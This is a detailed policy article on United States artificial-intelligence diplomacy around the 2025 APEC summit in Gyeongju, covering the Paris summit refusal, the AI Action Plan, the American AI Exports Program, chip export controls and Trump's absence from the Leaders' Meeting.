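# The United States and Artificial Intelligence at APEC 2025

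## US policy on international AI agreements before the Gyeongju summit

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, or APEC, brings together 21 governments around the Pacific to discuss trade, investment and growth. On 1 November 2025, at a summit in the South Korean city of Gyeongju, its leaders adopted the APEC AI Initiative, their first text devoted to artificial intelligence. The United States accepted the initiative, although the same administration had refused nine months earlier to sign a declaration on AI in Paris that about 60 countries endorsed. Between the two events, American officials repeatedly rejected what they called global governance of AI.

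### How APEC works

APEC began in 1989 as a meeting of ministers from 12 governments, and heads of government have met almost every year since 1993. The members now include the United States, China, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Mexico and most of the larger economies of South-East Asia. APEC calls them "member economies" because they include Hong Kong and Taiwan, which takes part as Chinese Taipei. The chair passes to a different member each year: Peru held it in 2024, South Korea in 2025 and China in 2026. The chair hosts the meetings, chooses the year's themes and steers the drafting, so it has a large say in which subjects get a text. South Korea chose AI as one of its subjects.

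Officials usually negotiate a text first, in working groups and at Senior Officials' Meetings, which take place several times a year. Ministers in a given field may adopt their own statement, as the digital and AI ministers did in Incheon on 4 August 2025. The leaders then adopt the most important documents at the annual summit, the Leaders' Meeting. Most of the wording is normally settled by then. A Worldcrunch commentary on international conferences in general described diplomats and experts working for weeks until only a few "bracketed", or disputed, passages remain for heads of government.

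APEC adopts these texts by consensus, so any one economy can block a sentence or the whole document. In 2018, at their meeting in Papua New Guinea, the leaders failed for the first time to agree on a declaration because the United States and China could not settle the wording on trade. The host issued a chair's statement instead. Even a text adopted by all 21 economies is not legally binding. APEC has no court and no penalties, so an economy that ignores what its leader accepted risks little more than embarrassment. A government wary of international rules therefore risks little by accepting an APEC text, and it has a say over every line. Accepting the Paris document carried just as little risk, but one government's objection could not stop it.

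### The Paris statement and the US refusal

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024. The first two meetings concentrated on safety. France moved the emphasis to investment, adoption and access, and invited far more people. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counted over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries and noted that this breadth made consensus much harder to reach.

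The summit's final document, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, set out six priorities: wider access to AI to narrow digital divides; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet"; and closer international cooperation on governance. The copy published by the Canadian Prime Minister's office ties the signatories' actions to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and describes the AI they hoped for as "human rights based" and "human-centric". The signatories also reaffirmed their support for two new UN initiatives, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel.

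CSIS found comparatively few practical commitments: a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effect on employment, and more engagement on environmental impact, though without substantial commitments. The statement was not legally binding.

CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories to the Paris AI Action Summit statement; other counts differ slightly. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the French presidency thought more countries might sign in the hours after the event. The APEC members that signed included China, Japan, Canada, Australia (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, 2025) and South Korea. South Korea, which would steer APEC's AI text later in the year, had therefore already endorsed a statement that Washington turned down.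 The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, although both had signed declarations at the earlier summits.

Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation. In his speech, which the transcript Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, preserves, he told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. He made four main points:

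- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for foreign countries and businesses.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship.
- The administration would pursue a "pro-worker growth path", on the view that AI would make people more productive and would not replace them.

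Vance argued against regulating AI, claiming that restrictions would protect incumbents. He asked his listeners to be suspicious when a dominant company requests safety rules. He also criticized two European laws, saying that the Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation" and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, left smaller firms with endless compliance bills. He warned foreign governments thinking of "tightening the screws" on US technology companies that America would not accept it.

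He also warned the summit that cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes chains a nation to a master that wants to get inside its information infrastructure. He cited CCTV cameras and 5G equipment as examples but did not name China. The German broadcaster DW connected the remark with DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up that had just released a cheap and capable reasoning model.

Vance also left room for international agreement, in a sentence that drew less notice. He argued that building trust between partners required "international regulatory regimes" that foster the creation of AI rather than strangle it. He invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". Vance was setting conditions on international rules rather than refusing to have any. American officials later used harsher language.

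Vance did not connect any of his four points to the decision not to sign. Reuters reported that the US government did not immediately explain the decision, and the Law Gazette, a British legal publication, wrote that it had declined to give its reasons. A British government spokesperson did give reasons for Britain's refusal, telling journalists that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Downing Street insisted that it had acted in Britain's own interest and was not following the Trump administration. Because Britain objected partly that the text did too little, its reasons are a poor guide to those of the US government.

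The American objections are known only from press reports. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the United States off. Unique Tokens reproduced that report as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The Times, in an article that Storyfa reposted, reported that US negotiators had pushed to remove phrases such as "inclusive", "sustainable" and "taking into account international frameworks". According to a different Times report, the United States stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites that report in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He says there was also widespread speculation that wording on diversity and inclusivity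 conflicted with the administration's priorities.

These accounts rest on unnamed or second-hand sources, but they overlap on two objections, to the role of international bodies and to the language of inclusion and sustainability. The published text is consistent with the accounts because it kept references to the environment and the UN. It left out existential risk, but this is weak evidence of American influence because the hosts had little interest in the subject themselves. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk was science fiction.

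France kept the disputed wording in the statement from the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris and issued it without the United States' signature. APEC could not have issued a leaders' declaration this way, because its rules require consensus among members.

### The international pillar of the AI Action Plan

The administration set out its policy more fully on 23 July 2025 in its national strategy, the AI Action Plan (archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The first two of the plan's three pillars cover domestic innovation and infrastructure. The third covers diplomacy and security. Its stated aim is to turn the American lead in computing and models into "an enduring global alliance", a goal repeated on the White House's *AI Action Plan* page.

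The administration's first aim was to export the whole AI "stack", from chips and models to applications and technical standards, to any country "willing to join America's AI alliance". It reasoned that countries that could not buy from America would buy from its rivals and come to depend on them. President Trump signed an executive order on AI exports the day the administration released its AI Action Plan.

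The offer came with conditions, as the administration wanted tighter enforcement of controls on advanced chips and new controls on the components of chip-making machines. Allies were to adopt matching restrictions and not "backfill" by selling to adversaries what American firms could not. The plan listed secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, as tools to use against allies that backfilled. It favoured "plurilateral" controls, agreed among a limited group of countries, over relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, which compares the American and Chinese AI plans, found the American plan's tone towards partners somewhat antagonistic and said it presented most of them as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into compliance.

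The passage closest to APEC's work has the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It names six bodies that have proposed AI governance frameworks or development strategies:

- the United Nations;
- the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD);
- the G7;
- the G20;
- the International Telecommunication Union, which sets telecommunications standards;
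- the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which manages internet domain names.

The plan's list does not name APEC, but it ends with "and others", which could include it. APEC may have been left out because its leaders had not yet adopted an AI text that US officials could object to, but the plan gives no explanation.

In America's AI Action Plan, the administration made three complaints about international bodies' work on AI. It said that too many had advocated burdensome regulation, that others had promoted vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas that did not match American values, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them in an attempt to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The second complaint put into an official document something close to what the press had reported about Paris, but the plan does not mention the Paris statement,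 so it does not establish why the US refused to sign it.

The plan instructs the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It also endorses cooperation among like-minded nations. The same pillar acknowledges that the most powerful AI systems may create new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it assigns American agencies to test frontier models with their developers. It calls for work with allies to secure international adoption of screening for synthetic DNA orders, but for the most part it leaves risk management to national institutions.

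A policy of working with "like-minded" countries is awkward to apply in APEC. Only some members fit that description, and China, the main US rival, has the same veto as the United States.

Two weeks after the plan's release, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the policy to an APEC audience in Incheon. He spoke on 5 August, the day after the digital ministers adopted their statement. In his prepared text, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios, 2025), he praised APEC as a forum founded to support economic growth and argued that AI did not change that purpose. He said progress comes from sovereignty and independence, "not global governance and technocratic control". He gave the member economies a choice between a European model of "fear and overregulation" and a deal with the United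 States.

He also said he hoped AI would be "a powerful tool for bilateral diplomacy", and most of what followed was bilateral. On the eve of the Gyeongju summit, the law firm Mintz published *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*. Although the title calls the approach multilateral, the article lists separate understandings with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia, Vietnam and Japan, mainly about trade, critical minerals and supply chains. Mintz noted that many of them were non-binding. The administration evidently had no objection to non-binding commitments in themselves, at least when it negotiated them with one government at a time.

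### The speech at the United Nations

Kratsios stated the US position most bluntly on 24 September 2025, five weeks before the Gyeongju summit, when he told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. South Korea, the APEC host, held the Council's presidency that month, and President Lee Jae Myung chaired the debate on AI. At the time, his officials were preparing a text on AI for APEC leaders to adopt.

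How much this ruled out depends on what "global governance" means. The speech paired the phrase with centralised control, which suggests an international authority with power over what countries and companies may build. No APEC text could create one. Kratsios has also used the phrase more loosely. In New Delhi the following February, he said the administration had "now said many times" that it rejected global governance (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He criticised the UN's Global Dialogue, a discussion forum with no regulatory power, for its "general atmosphere of fear". He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy, and advised governments against international efforts that were "purely symbolic". If the phrase is read this way, the administration could also object to a non-binding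 declaration, either for its wording or for being purely symbolic.

The administration was willing to pursue some international projects involving AI, even at the UN. On 23 September, the day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. The administration may have been comfortable with this effort because the United States had proposed it and would lead it.

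South Korea's negotiators could rule out a new supervisory body, and the Paris statement's language on inclusion, sustainability and the UN looked risky. They had less evidence of what the United States would accept. Vance had asked for international regimes that help the AI industry grow, the Action Plan told American diplomats to argue for such approaches in existing bodies, and Kratsios had praised APEC's work on growth. But all 21 APEC economies had to accept the text, so the United States could block any sentence it disliked, and so could China, which had signed the Paris statement.

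## How the US promoted American AI exports through APEC

In his speech in Incheon on 5 August 2025, Michael Kratsios offered the other APEC economies American AI technology, with federal financing to help pay for it. Apart from negotiating texts, most of what the United States did about AI in APEC was part of the export programme behind that offer. American officials also brought a small fund and a project to the forum, but made their larger agreements with individual governments.

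### The speech in Incheon and the Chinese reply

Kratsios gave the keynote at the Global Digital and AI Forum, an event attached to the digital ministers' meeting. Asia Business Daily's report *European Model Is One of Fear and Overregulation* described the speech as the real start of American AI export diplomacy. Kratsios argued that American companies led in AI infrastructure and applications, and that even rival systems rested on American models and discoveries. He said the next breakthroughs would come "with and on American technology", so countries that wanted to use them would need American infrastructure already in place. He called AI a tool of bilateral diplomacy, meaning that Washington could strengthen its friendships by packaging that infrastructure for each customer.

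Kratsios also addressed the worry that buyers would lose control of their own systems. He said the administration wanted its customers to have the AI sovereignty, data privacy and technical customisation they demanded. One of the two reasons he gave to believe this was the American attachment to property rights, freedom and "even to endless lawsuits", which he said guarded against danger to a customer's sovereignty. He presumably meant that courts can restrain both American companies and the American government.

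The second was support for open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numerical values learned in training, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. A closed model normally stays on servers the developer or its partners control. Kratsios acknowledged that governments and large national companies could not always use closed models for sensitive data.

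Kratsios presented European-style regulation and an American deal as alternatives, but a country could have both. South Korea, which hosted him, had already passed a general law on AI when he spoke, and it signed a technology agreement with Washington less than three months after his speech. Although Kratsios addressed "each of the APEC economies", the offer was not open to all 21 members. The administration intended the packages for allies and partners, partly to keep Chinese technology out of the same markets.

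At the same event, China's vice minister of industry and information technology called for openness, global governance and a more equitable sharing of AI's benefits (Yoo, 2025, *China calls for multilateral AI cooperation, contrasting US export pitch at APEC*). China had published a plan for AI governance centred on the United Nations a few days after the American AI Action Plan appeared. *US, China pitch AI action plans at APEC events* (Yoo, 2025) described both officials as promoting national strategies for global dominance, with South Korea as mediator. The Chinese appeal was therefore no less self-interested than the American one, but it offered smaller economies a voice in making rules, whereas Kratsios offered equipment and credit.

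### How the American AI Exports Program works

Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed with the AI Action Plan, directed the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), leaves the design of the packages to industry. Companies form a group, called a consortium, and propose a full-stack package with five layers:

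- hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking;
- data pipelines and labelling systems, which prepare data for use by AI models;
- AI models and systems;
- security and cybersecurity measures;
- applications for particular uses, such as education, healthcare or agriculture.

Each consortium must also identify target countries or regions, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal support it wants. The Secretary of Commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the White House science office that Kratsios directs.

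Three federal bodies can help finance the chosen packages, according to *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. The Export-Import Bank provides direct loans and loan guarantees. The International Development Finance Corporation can take equity stakes, co-finance projects, guarantee credit and sell political risk insurance, which covers investors against events such as expropriation. The Trade and Development Agency pays for technical assistance and feasibility studies. Most of this support is credit, investment or insurance rather than aid. The Export-Import Bank added a dedicated initiative, ExportAI, on 21 May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

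The Commerce Department launched the programme on 21 October 2025, ten days before the APEC Leaders' Meeting. Mintz reported that it began by asking the public how the programme should work. The department did not open its call for proposals until 1 April 2026, although Kratsios had said in Incheon that the programme was already "fielding proposals". Throughout South Korea's year as chair, American officials were therefore promoting packages that no APEC economy could yet buy through the programme.

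The call, published in the Federal Register (2026), set the terms for "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that can apply before identifying a buyer. An American company without a foreign parent must lead each consortium as its "anchor member". The department presumes that the hardware meets its test for American content if at least 51 percent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, although it can accept less. American persons or companies must own and control at least 51 percent of any firm that holds the rights to a model in the package. A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American-owned company deploys, adapts and supports it, unless the model comes from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Companies from those countries may not take part, even as subcontractors or local partners.

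Firms from other APEC economies can join a consortium, and the ownership test for data systems, security and applications excludes only countries of concern. In exceptional cases, a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" may supply the models or the largest share of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country. A South Korean developer could therefore supply the model in a package for South Korea but not in one for Vietnam.

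### Packages and buyers by late 2026

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the time the call closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). That was three times the government's internal estimate, according to the news agency IANS in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). IANS also reported that officials worried the Commerce and State Departments had too few staff for the commercial diplomacy expected of them.

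The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026, about two months later than its timetable implied for the last applications. Only 19 companies lead them, since several lead more than one. The lead companies include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). By then the administration had officially replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program.

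American commercial diplomats now offer the packages to foreign customers from what the Commerce Department calls a "menu". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, which includes Salesforce's cloud architecture running on American infrastructure, data management from Informatica, and AI agents that use both Salesforce's models and other companies'. Selected consortia get priority in meetings with foreign governments, faster reviews of export licences and referrals for federal finance.

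Selected applicants do not get a contract. The call for proposals did not require them to name a customer, and press accounts of the selection identified no buyers in APEC economies. A second route, which opened on 30 November, may produce sales sooner. It is for "on-demand" consortia that form around a specific foreign deal and need to supply only the layers it requires.

The largest government agreement on chips that month was with Qatar, which is not an APEC member. The Commerce Department (2026) announced a partnership to allow exports of advanced American semiconductors worth tens of billions of dollars, but did not present it as a sale under the exports programme. The deal suggests that a government with enough money and political access can negotiate directly with Washington instead of buying through the programme.

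### US money and projects in APEC

American officials tied far smaller sums to APEC itself. During APEC meetings in southern China in early 2026, Casey Mace, the US senior official for APEC, said the administration had launched a $20 million fund to help partner economies in the region adopt American AI. The Reuters report of these remarks, which Baird Maritime carried as *US showcases AI and fisheries tech at APEC*, did not list any recipients or spending. Twenty million dollars would not buy much computing equipment, so the fund is better suited to training, advice or small trials than to the infrastructure Kratsios had advertised.

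The fund was also part of US competition with China, the host. In the same report, a State Department spokesperson accused Chinese AI of promoting Communist Party propaganda and censorship. China says it supports global cooperation on AI governance and has rejected earlier Western claims that its technology exports enable censorship.

The United States also proposed an APEC project, "Digital Trade Policy Dialogues and AI Innovation", which began in March 2026 and should run until September 2027. The APEC (2026) project database lists the Office of the US Trade Representative as the lead agency and Australia, Malaysia, Thailand and Chinese Taipei as co-sponsors. Officials and companies will hold one policy dialogue in 2026 and another in 2027, and the organisers will publish a collection of case studies on successful uses of AI, with challenges and recommendations. The database gives the project's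 cost as $0, probably because it is self-funded and does not draw on APEC's budget, so the figure is not a good indication of what Washington will spend.

Though small, the project is the clearest case of the United States working on AI through APEC's own processes. The American proposal cites the Incheon statement and the APEC AI Initiative as its basis, so the United States was making use of texts it had accepted. The proposal's aim of an "enabling environment for industry-led AI innovation" also gives those texts an American emphasis.

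A much larger American fund for the region has no formal connection with APEC. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that the State Department offered $200 million in foreign assistance to spread low-cost smartphones capable of running AI across the Indo-Pacific. Phone makers and mobile operators had until 20 May to apply, and the awards depended on Congress providing the money. The phones must run a "trusted" operating system such as Android or iOS. The Indo-Pacific also includes India, which is not an APEC member, and leaves out Peru, Chile and Mexico, which are.

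### Agreements with Japan, South Korea and Malaysia

Trump signed technology memorandums with Japan and South Korea in late October 2025, during the Asian tour that took him to Gyeongju. *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments*, a client note by Heidlage and Ngiow for the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, found the two memorandums nearly identical. Both cover the development and adoption of AI, research security, 6G mobile networks, biotechnology, quantum computing and space. The countries also promised to align "pro-innovation" technology standards and protect children online. Japan's memorandum adds open mobile-network standards and fusion energy, while South Korea's adds advanced manufacturing.

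In its agreements with Japan and South Korea, the United States undertook to promote exports of their components for the AI stack, and they undertook to do the same for American ones. This put the two countries in a better position than Kratsios had offered in Incheon, where he spoke of the other economies as customers. However, under rules that the Commerce Department published five months later, Japanese and South Korean companies can supply parts of an American package for a third country but cannot lead the consortium. The exception for national champions applies only in their home countries.

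The largest sums announced on the tour were for investment in the United States rather than purchases of American exports. Japan confirmed plans to invest up to $550 billion, and South Korea repeated commitments tied to its $350 billion pledge. Heidlage and Ngiow cautioned that neither the projects nor the figures were final. According to Mintz, Malaysian firms promised to buy about $150 billion of American goods over five years, but that total includes aerospace as well as semiconductors and data-centre equipment.

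Multinationals pledged $6 billion of investment in South Korea that week, including a large project by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The chip designer Nvidia also announced sales of AI processors to South Korean customers. The administration welcomed such business, but none of it came through the exports programme, which had not yet invited proposals.

### Sovereignty or dependence

An American package gives a country the sovereignty that Kratsios promised at some layers more than at others. Open-weight models come closest, because a government that has downloaded one can keep its data at home and keep using the model even if relations with Washington worsen. But the programme does not require packages to include open-weight models, and a government still needs chips to run them.

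The United States keeps some control over chips after they are sold, and it tightened that control three days after the Commerce Department named the first packages. On 19 November 2026 the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, brought in new rules, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers these countries to carry a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up with users whom the United States wants to exclude. All but Brazil are APEC members. Malaysia and Thailand also co-sponsor the American project on digital trade, and Malaysian firms had promised a year earlier to buy American semiconductors.

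The new licence requirement for these countries does not apply to companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting rules. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian company building the same facility needs one. For a government that wants its computing power to be nationally owned, this is the opposite of what Kratsios described.

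A separate part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A data centre's owner or operator must obtain a US licence if it starts providing large amounts of advanced computing power to a company based in China or another country on the same US restricted list, even if the chips arrived lawfully years earlier. The bureau also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules. Designation under the exports programme can speed up the review of a licence but, according to the call for proposals, does not guarantee approval.

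In 2026 the US government also applied export controls to AI models, issuing a directive that covered models made by Anthropic, a leading American developer. A legal analysis listed on Just Security's *export controls* page called the breadth of the order unprecedented. Another article there described India as hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because the United States was moving away from a rules-based export system. India is not in APEC, but any APEC economy that buys an American model hosted by an American company could reason the same way.

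The administration responds that the controls protect security and that the alternative is worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that without the controls, Chinese companies could rent the computing power they cannot buy and use it to train models for weapons development or cyberattacks. The State Department describes its smartphone programme as a way to keep partners' digital infrastructure "secure, autonomous, and free from coercion". This is a serious argument for preferring an American supplier to a Chinese one, but it does not show that the American supplier's customers are independent.

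Kratsios described the strategy more candidly to Congress in September 2025. He said the government should help spread American technology so that, by the time China could make enough chips of its own, American ones would be "already there and already around the world". The plan makes sense only if customers find it hard to switch once they have built on American equipment, so some dependence is part of the purpose. The executive order is consistent with this, as it aims to reduce international reliance on adversaries' technology by deploying American technology in its place.

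Other critics accept the aim of exporting American AI but doubt that the programme will advance it. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft rather than approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had recommended reserving public money for strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver, and fitting projects to the importing countries' objectives and constraints. In July 2026, David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, pointed to the programme's 78 applications and called the contest "a race America has to win". The applications show that American companies want government help with selling, which is not evidence of demand from foreign governments.

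Those governments have alternatives, at least for models. On OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. One platform's developers are a poor guide to what ministries buy, but the figure shows how much competition the American offer faces in models, the layer where customers can most easily be independent. The call for proposals bars those Chinese models from every American package.

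## Who represented the US in Gyeongju

President Trump spent two days in South Korea during the week of the 2025 APEC summit but flew home before the leaders met. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took his place at the Leaders' Meeting on 31 October and 1 November, where the leaders adopted their first text on AI. Casey Mace, the US senior official for APEC, explained to reporters why the president had left.

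### Trump's two days in South Korea

On 29 October Trump spoke at the CEO Summit, a separate business conference held in the same week as the Leaders' Meeting. He talked for about an hour at the Gyeongju Arts Center. Bessent and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, appeared alongside him and greeted Korean business leaders, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Trump's Special Address on the 29th* (2025).

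AI was one of many topics in Trump's speech. The Office of the Federal Register's catalogue entry, *Remarks at an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation CEOs Luncheon in Gyeongju, South Korea* (2025), lists about fifty subjects, including "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", semiconductor manufacturing, plans to expand electricity capacity, tariffs, interest rates, coal, shipbuilding and the war in Ukraine. Trump also mentioned Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Trump's listeners could buy American chips or invest in American factories, but they had no part in negotiating APEC's texts.

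President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea addressed the same conference that day and made AI his main theme. He told more than 1,700 business leaders that AI was now the core force behind sustainable development, and he promoted the initiative that South Korea wanted APEC to adopt, as reported in Financial News' *Lee Proposes 'AI Initiative'* (2025). Trump and Lee then met for a working lunch at the Gyeongju National Museum, where their public remarks began at about 2:50 p.m., according to the US government's document archive, govinfo (2025). The two countries' technology agreement dates from the same visit.

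On 30 October Trump met Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, in Busan. An open microphone had caught Trump predicting that the meeting would last three or four hours and that he would then fly back to Washington. It lasted an hour and 40 minutes, according to the Associated Press article *Trump no-show at big Asian economic forum may risk US reputation*, and Trump left the same day. On social media he celebrated the meeting as a "G2", a play on G7 and G20.

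The two presidents agreed to ease their trade war. Trump announced that he would cut tariffs on China and that Beijing had agreed to allow exports of rare earths and buy American soybeans. Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* described the result as a one-year deal that partially rolled back both trade and technology controls, although none of the terms Trump announced were about technology.

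### Bessent at the Leaders' Meeting

Bessent attended on Trump's behalf when the meeting opened on 31 October. He said the United States was rebalancing its trade relationships so that "each country operates on fair and reciprocal terms", and investing with its partners in production networks that would depend less on vulnerable sectors (Kim, Kim and Wu, *Trump may have skipped APEC*, 2025). His prepared remarks for that day cover trade, supply chains and investment, but do not mention AI.

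That omission means little by itself, because the opening session was about trade and investment. The leaders discussed AI the next day, in a session that also covered demographic change and cultural industries. Bessent was still in Gyeongju then. The Associated Press' *APEC Summit Wraps Up After Trump-Xi Agreement on Trade Truce* (2025) lists him in the leaders' group photograph of 1 November, and he probably occupied the American seat for the AI discussion as well. Press coverage of the day does not establish whether he or another American spoke in that session, or what the United States said, so the American position on AI at the summit has to be inferred from the text the leaders adopted and from what other officials had said earlier in the year.

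Other economies also attended without their leaders. In the photograph, Bessent stands in the back row with deputy prime ministers from Russia and Papua New Guinea and ministers from Peru and Mexico. Taiwan sent an envoy, as it does every year. Xi stayed to the end of the meeting. Trump had been in South Korea the day before it began, so his absence looked more like a choice than those of the other missing leaders.

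### Casey Mace and the explanation for Trump's absence

Mace represented the United States at APEC's Senior Officials' Meetings, and a few months later he announced the $20 million AI fund in China. When a reporter in Gyeongju asked about Trump's early departure, Mace said that "schedules don't always align" and that the president could not stay for every event, according to VOV World (2025), the international service of Vietnamese state radio. Mace added that Trump's two days in South Korea signaled American commitment to APEC, which he called an important platform for advancing the US economic agenda, and that the United States had taken part in the week in a "robust" way.

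Mace's account of the week's activity is fair, since Trump gave a long speech at an APEC conference and several members of his cabinet travelled with him. But it does little to explain his absence from the leaders' meeting, which took place the day after he left. Trump had said before seeing Xi that he meant to go straight home. Mace also counted the speech to executives and the meetings with individual presidents as participation in APEC, although none of these gave Trump a part in the leaders' discussion.

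### Xi's proposal for a world AI body

Xi presented China as the defender of open trade. He told the opening session that turbulent times required more cooperation and asked the other leaders to keep supply chains stable. Kim and colleagues read the request as a retort to American efforts to move supply chains out of China. In written remarks to the CEO Summit, Xi invited companies to invest in China.

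On 1 November, Xi asked the APEC leaders to support a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Reuters reported that the body could set rules for governing AI and promote cooperation between countries, and would make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials have said it could be headquartered in Shanghai. China had announced the idea earlier in the year, but Xi had not spoken about it before.

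Economists define a public good as something that many people can use at once and that nobody can easily keep from others, such as a lighthouse or a scientific discovery. Xi used the term more loosely, saying that AI should benefit people in all countries and regions. That appeals to governments that fear having to buy the technology on someone else's terms. It also suits China commercially, since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek offer cheap models and a body in Shanghai would give Beijing a large say in the rules.

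An organisation that writes rules for AI is close to what Kratsios had rejected at the UN Security Council in September. The US could keep an endorsement of the plan out of an APEC text, but it could not stop China from founding the organisation with any willing countries. Xi could therefore gain from the speech without APEC's approval. He presented leaders and senior ministers with an alternative to the American approach, and Trump was not there to argue against it.

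### Did the absence cost the US influence?

Most of the criticism came before the leaders had finished meeting, so it consists of predictions. The Associated Press wrote that skipping the summit risked worsening America's reputation in a forum whose members account for more than half of global trade in goods, and that attendance matters in Asian diplomacy. Michael Green, who worked on the National Security Council under George W. Bush and now heads the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, said Trump did not seem to want to be constrained by a coherent strategy. Go Myong-hyun of South Korea's Institute of National Security Strategy expected the American reputation to suffer but thought it too early to say whether American strength was declining.

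Wang Yiwei, who teaches international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, went furthest, describing a consensus that the United States was either missing from APEC or present with less input and no leadership. Wang has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but he also said that China could not lead the world without American cooperation and did not want to, and that he hoped Trump would come to the next summit, in China.

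Leif-Eric Easley, of Ewha Womans University in Seoul, had a different complaint. He credited Trump and Xi with averting the worst outcomes for world trade when they met, but said APEC should be more than a venue for a truce. He listed coordinating standards for digital innovation among the jobs that needed a wider effort (Kim and colleagues). A deal between two presidents does not advance that work, which takes time and officials from many governments.

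The argument that Trump's absence made little difference rests on how APEC produces its documents. Officials do most of the negotiating, and Bessent could use the American veto as effectively as Trump. South Korea also had reason to handle American objections carefully, because it wanted to avoid a repeat of the failed 2018 summit.

The result on trade supports this view. Analysts told Reuters that the general declaration reflected Washington's views. Unlike the previous year's, it did not mention multilateralism or the World Trade Organization. Heo Yoon, a professor of international trade at Sogang University in Seoul, said member countries had acknowledged, at least to some degree, that a free-trade order based on multilateralism and the WTO would be hard to restore. He and other analysts also thought the members had been wary of portraying China as the defender of multilateralism and the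 United States as undermining it. Heo doubted that many governments could imagine a new trade order without the United States.

Jeonghun Min, a professor at South Korea's National Diplomatic Academy, was less sure that Washington had got its way. He told the Associated Press that the declaration avoided directly supporting "free and open trade" but endorsed economic cooperation in terms that carried much of the same meaning. The leaders also said they remained committed to APEC's 2020 vision of a free and open trading environment.

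This evidence all concerns trade, where the United States could back its preferences with tariffs. It had no comparable threat to make over a voluntary text on AI, so the trade result does not necessarily apply there. The evidence does show that an economy can shape an APEC document without its leader present. By being absent, Trump gave up the chance to persuade other leaders of a view of how the world should manage AI. Bessent could hold the American position on a text, but he was a poor match for Xi at that kind of persuasion.

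### Trump in Shenzhen, November 2026
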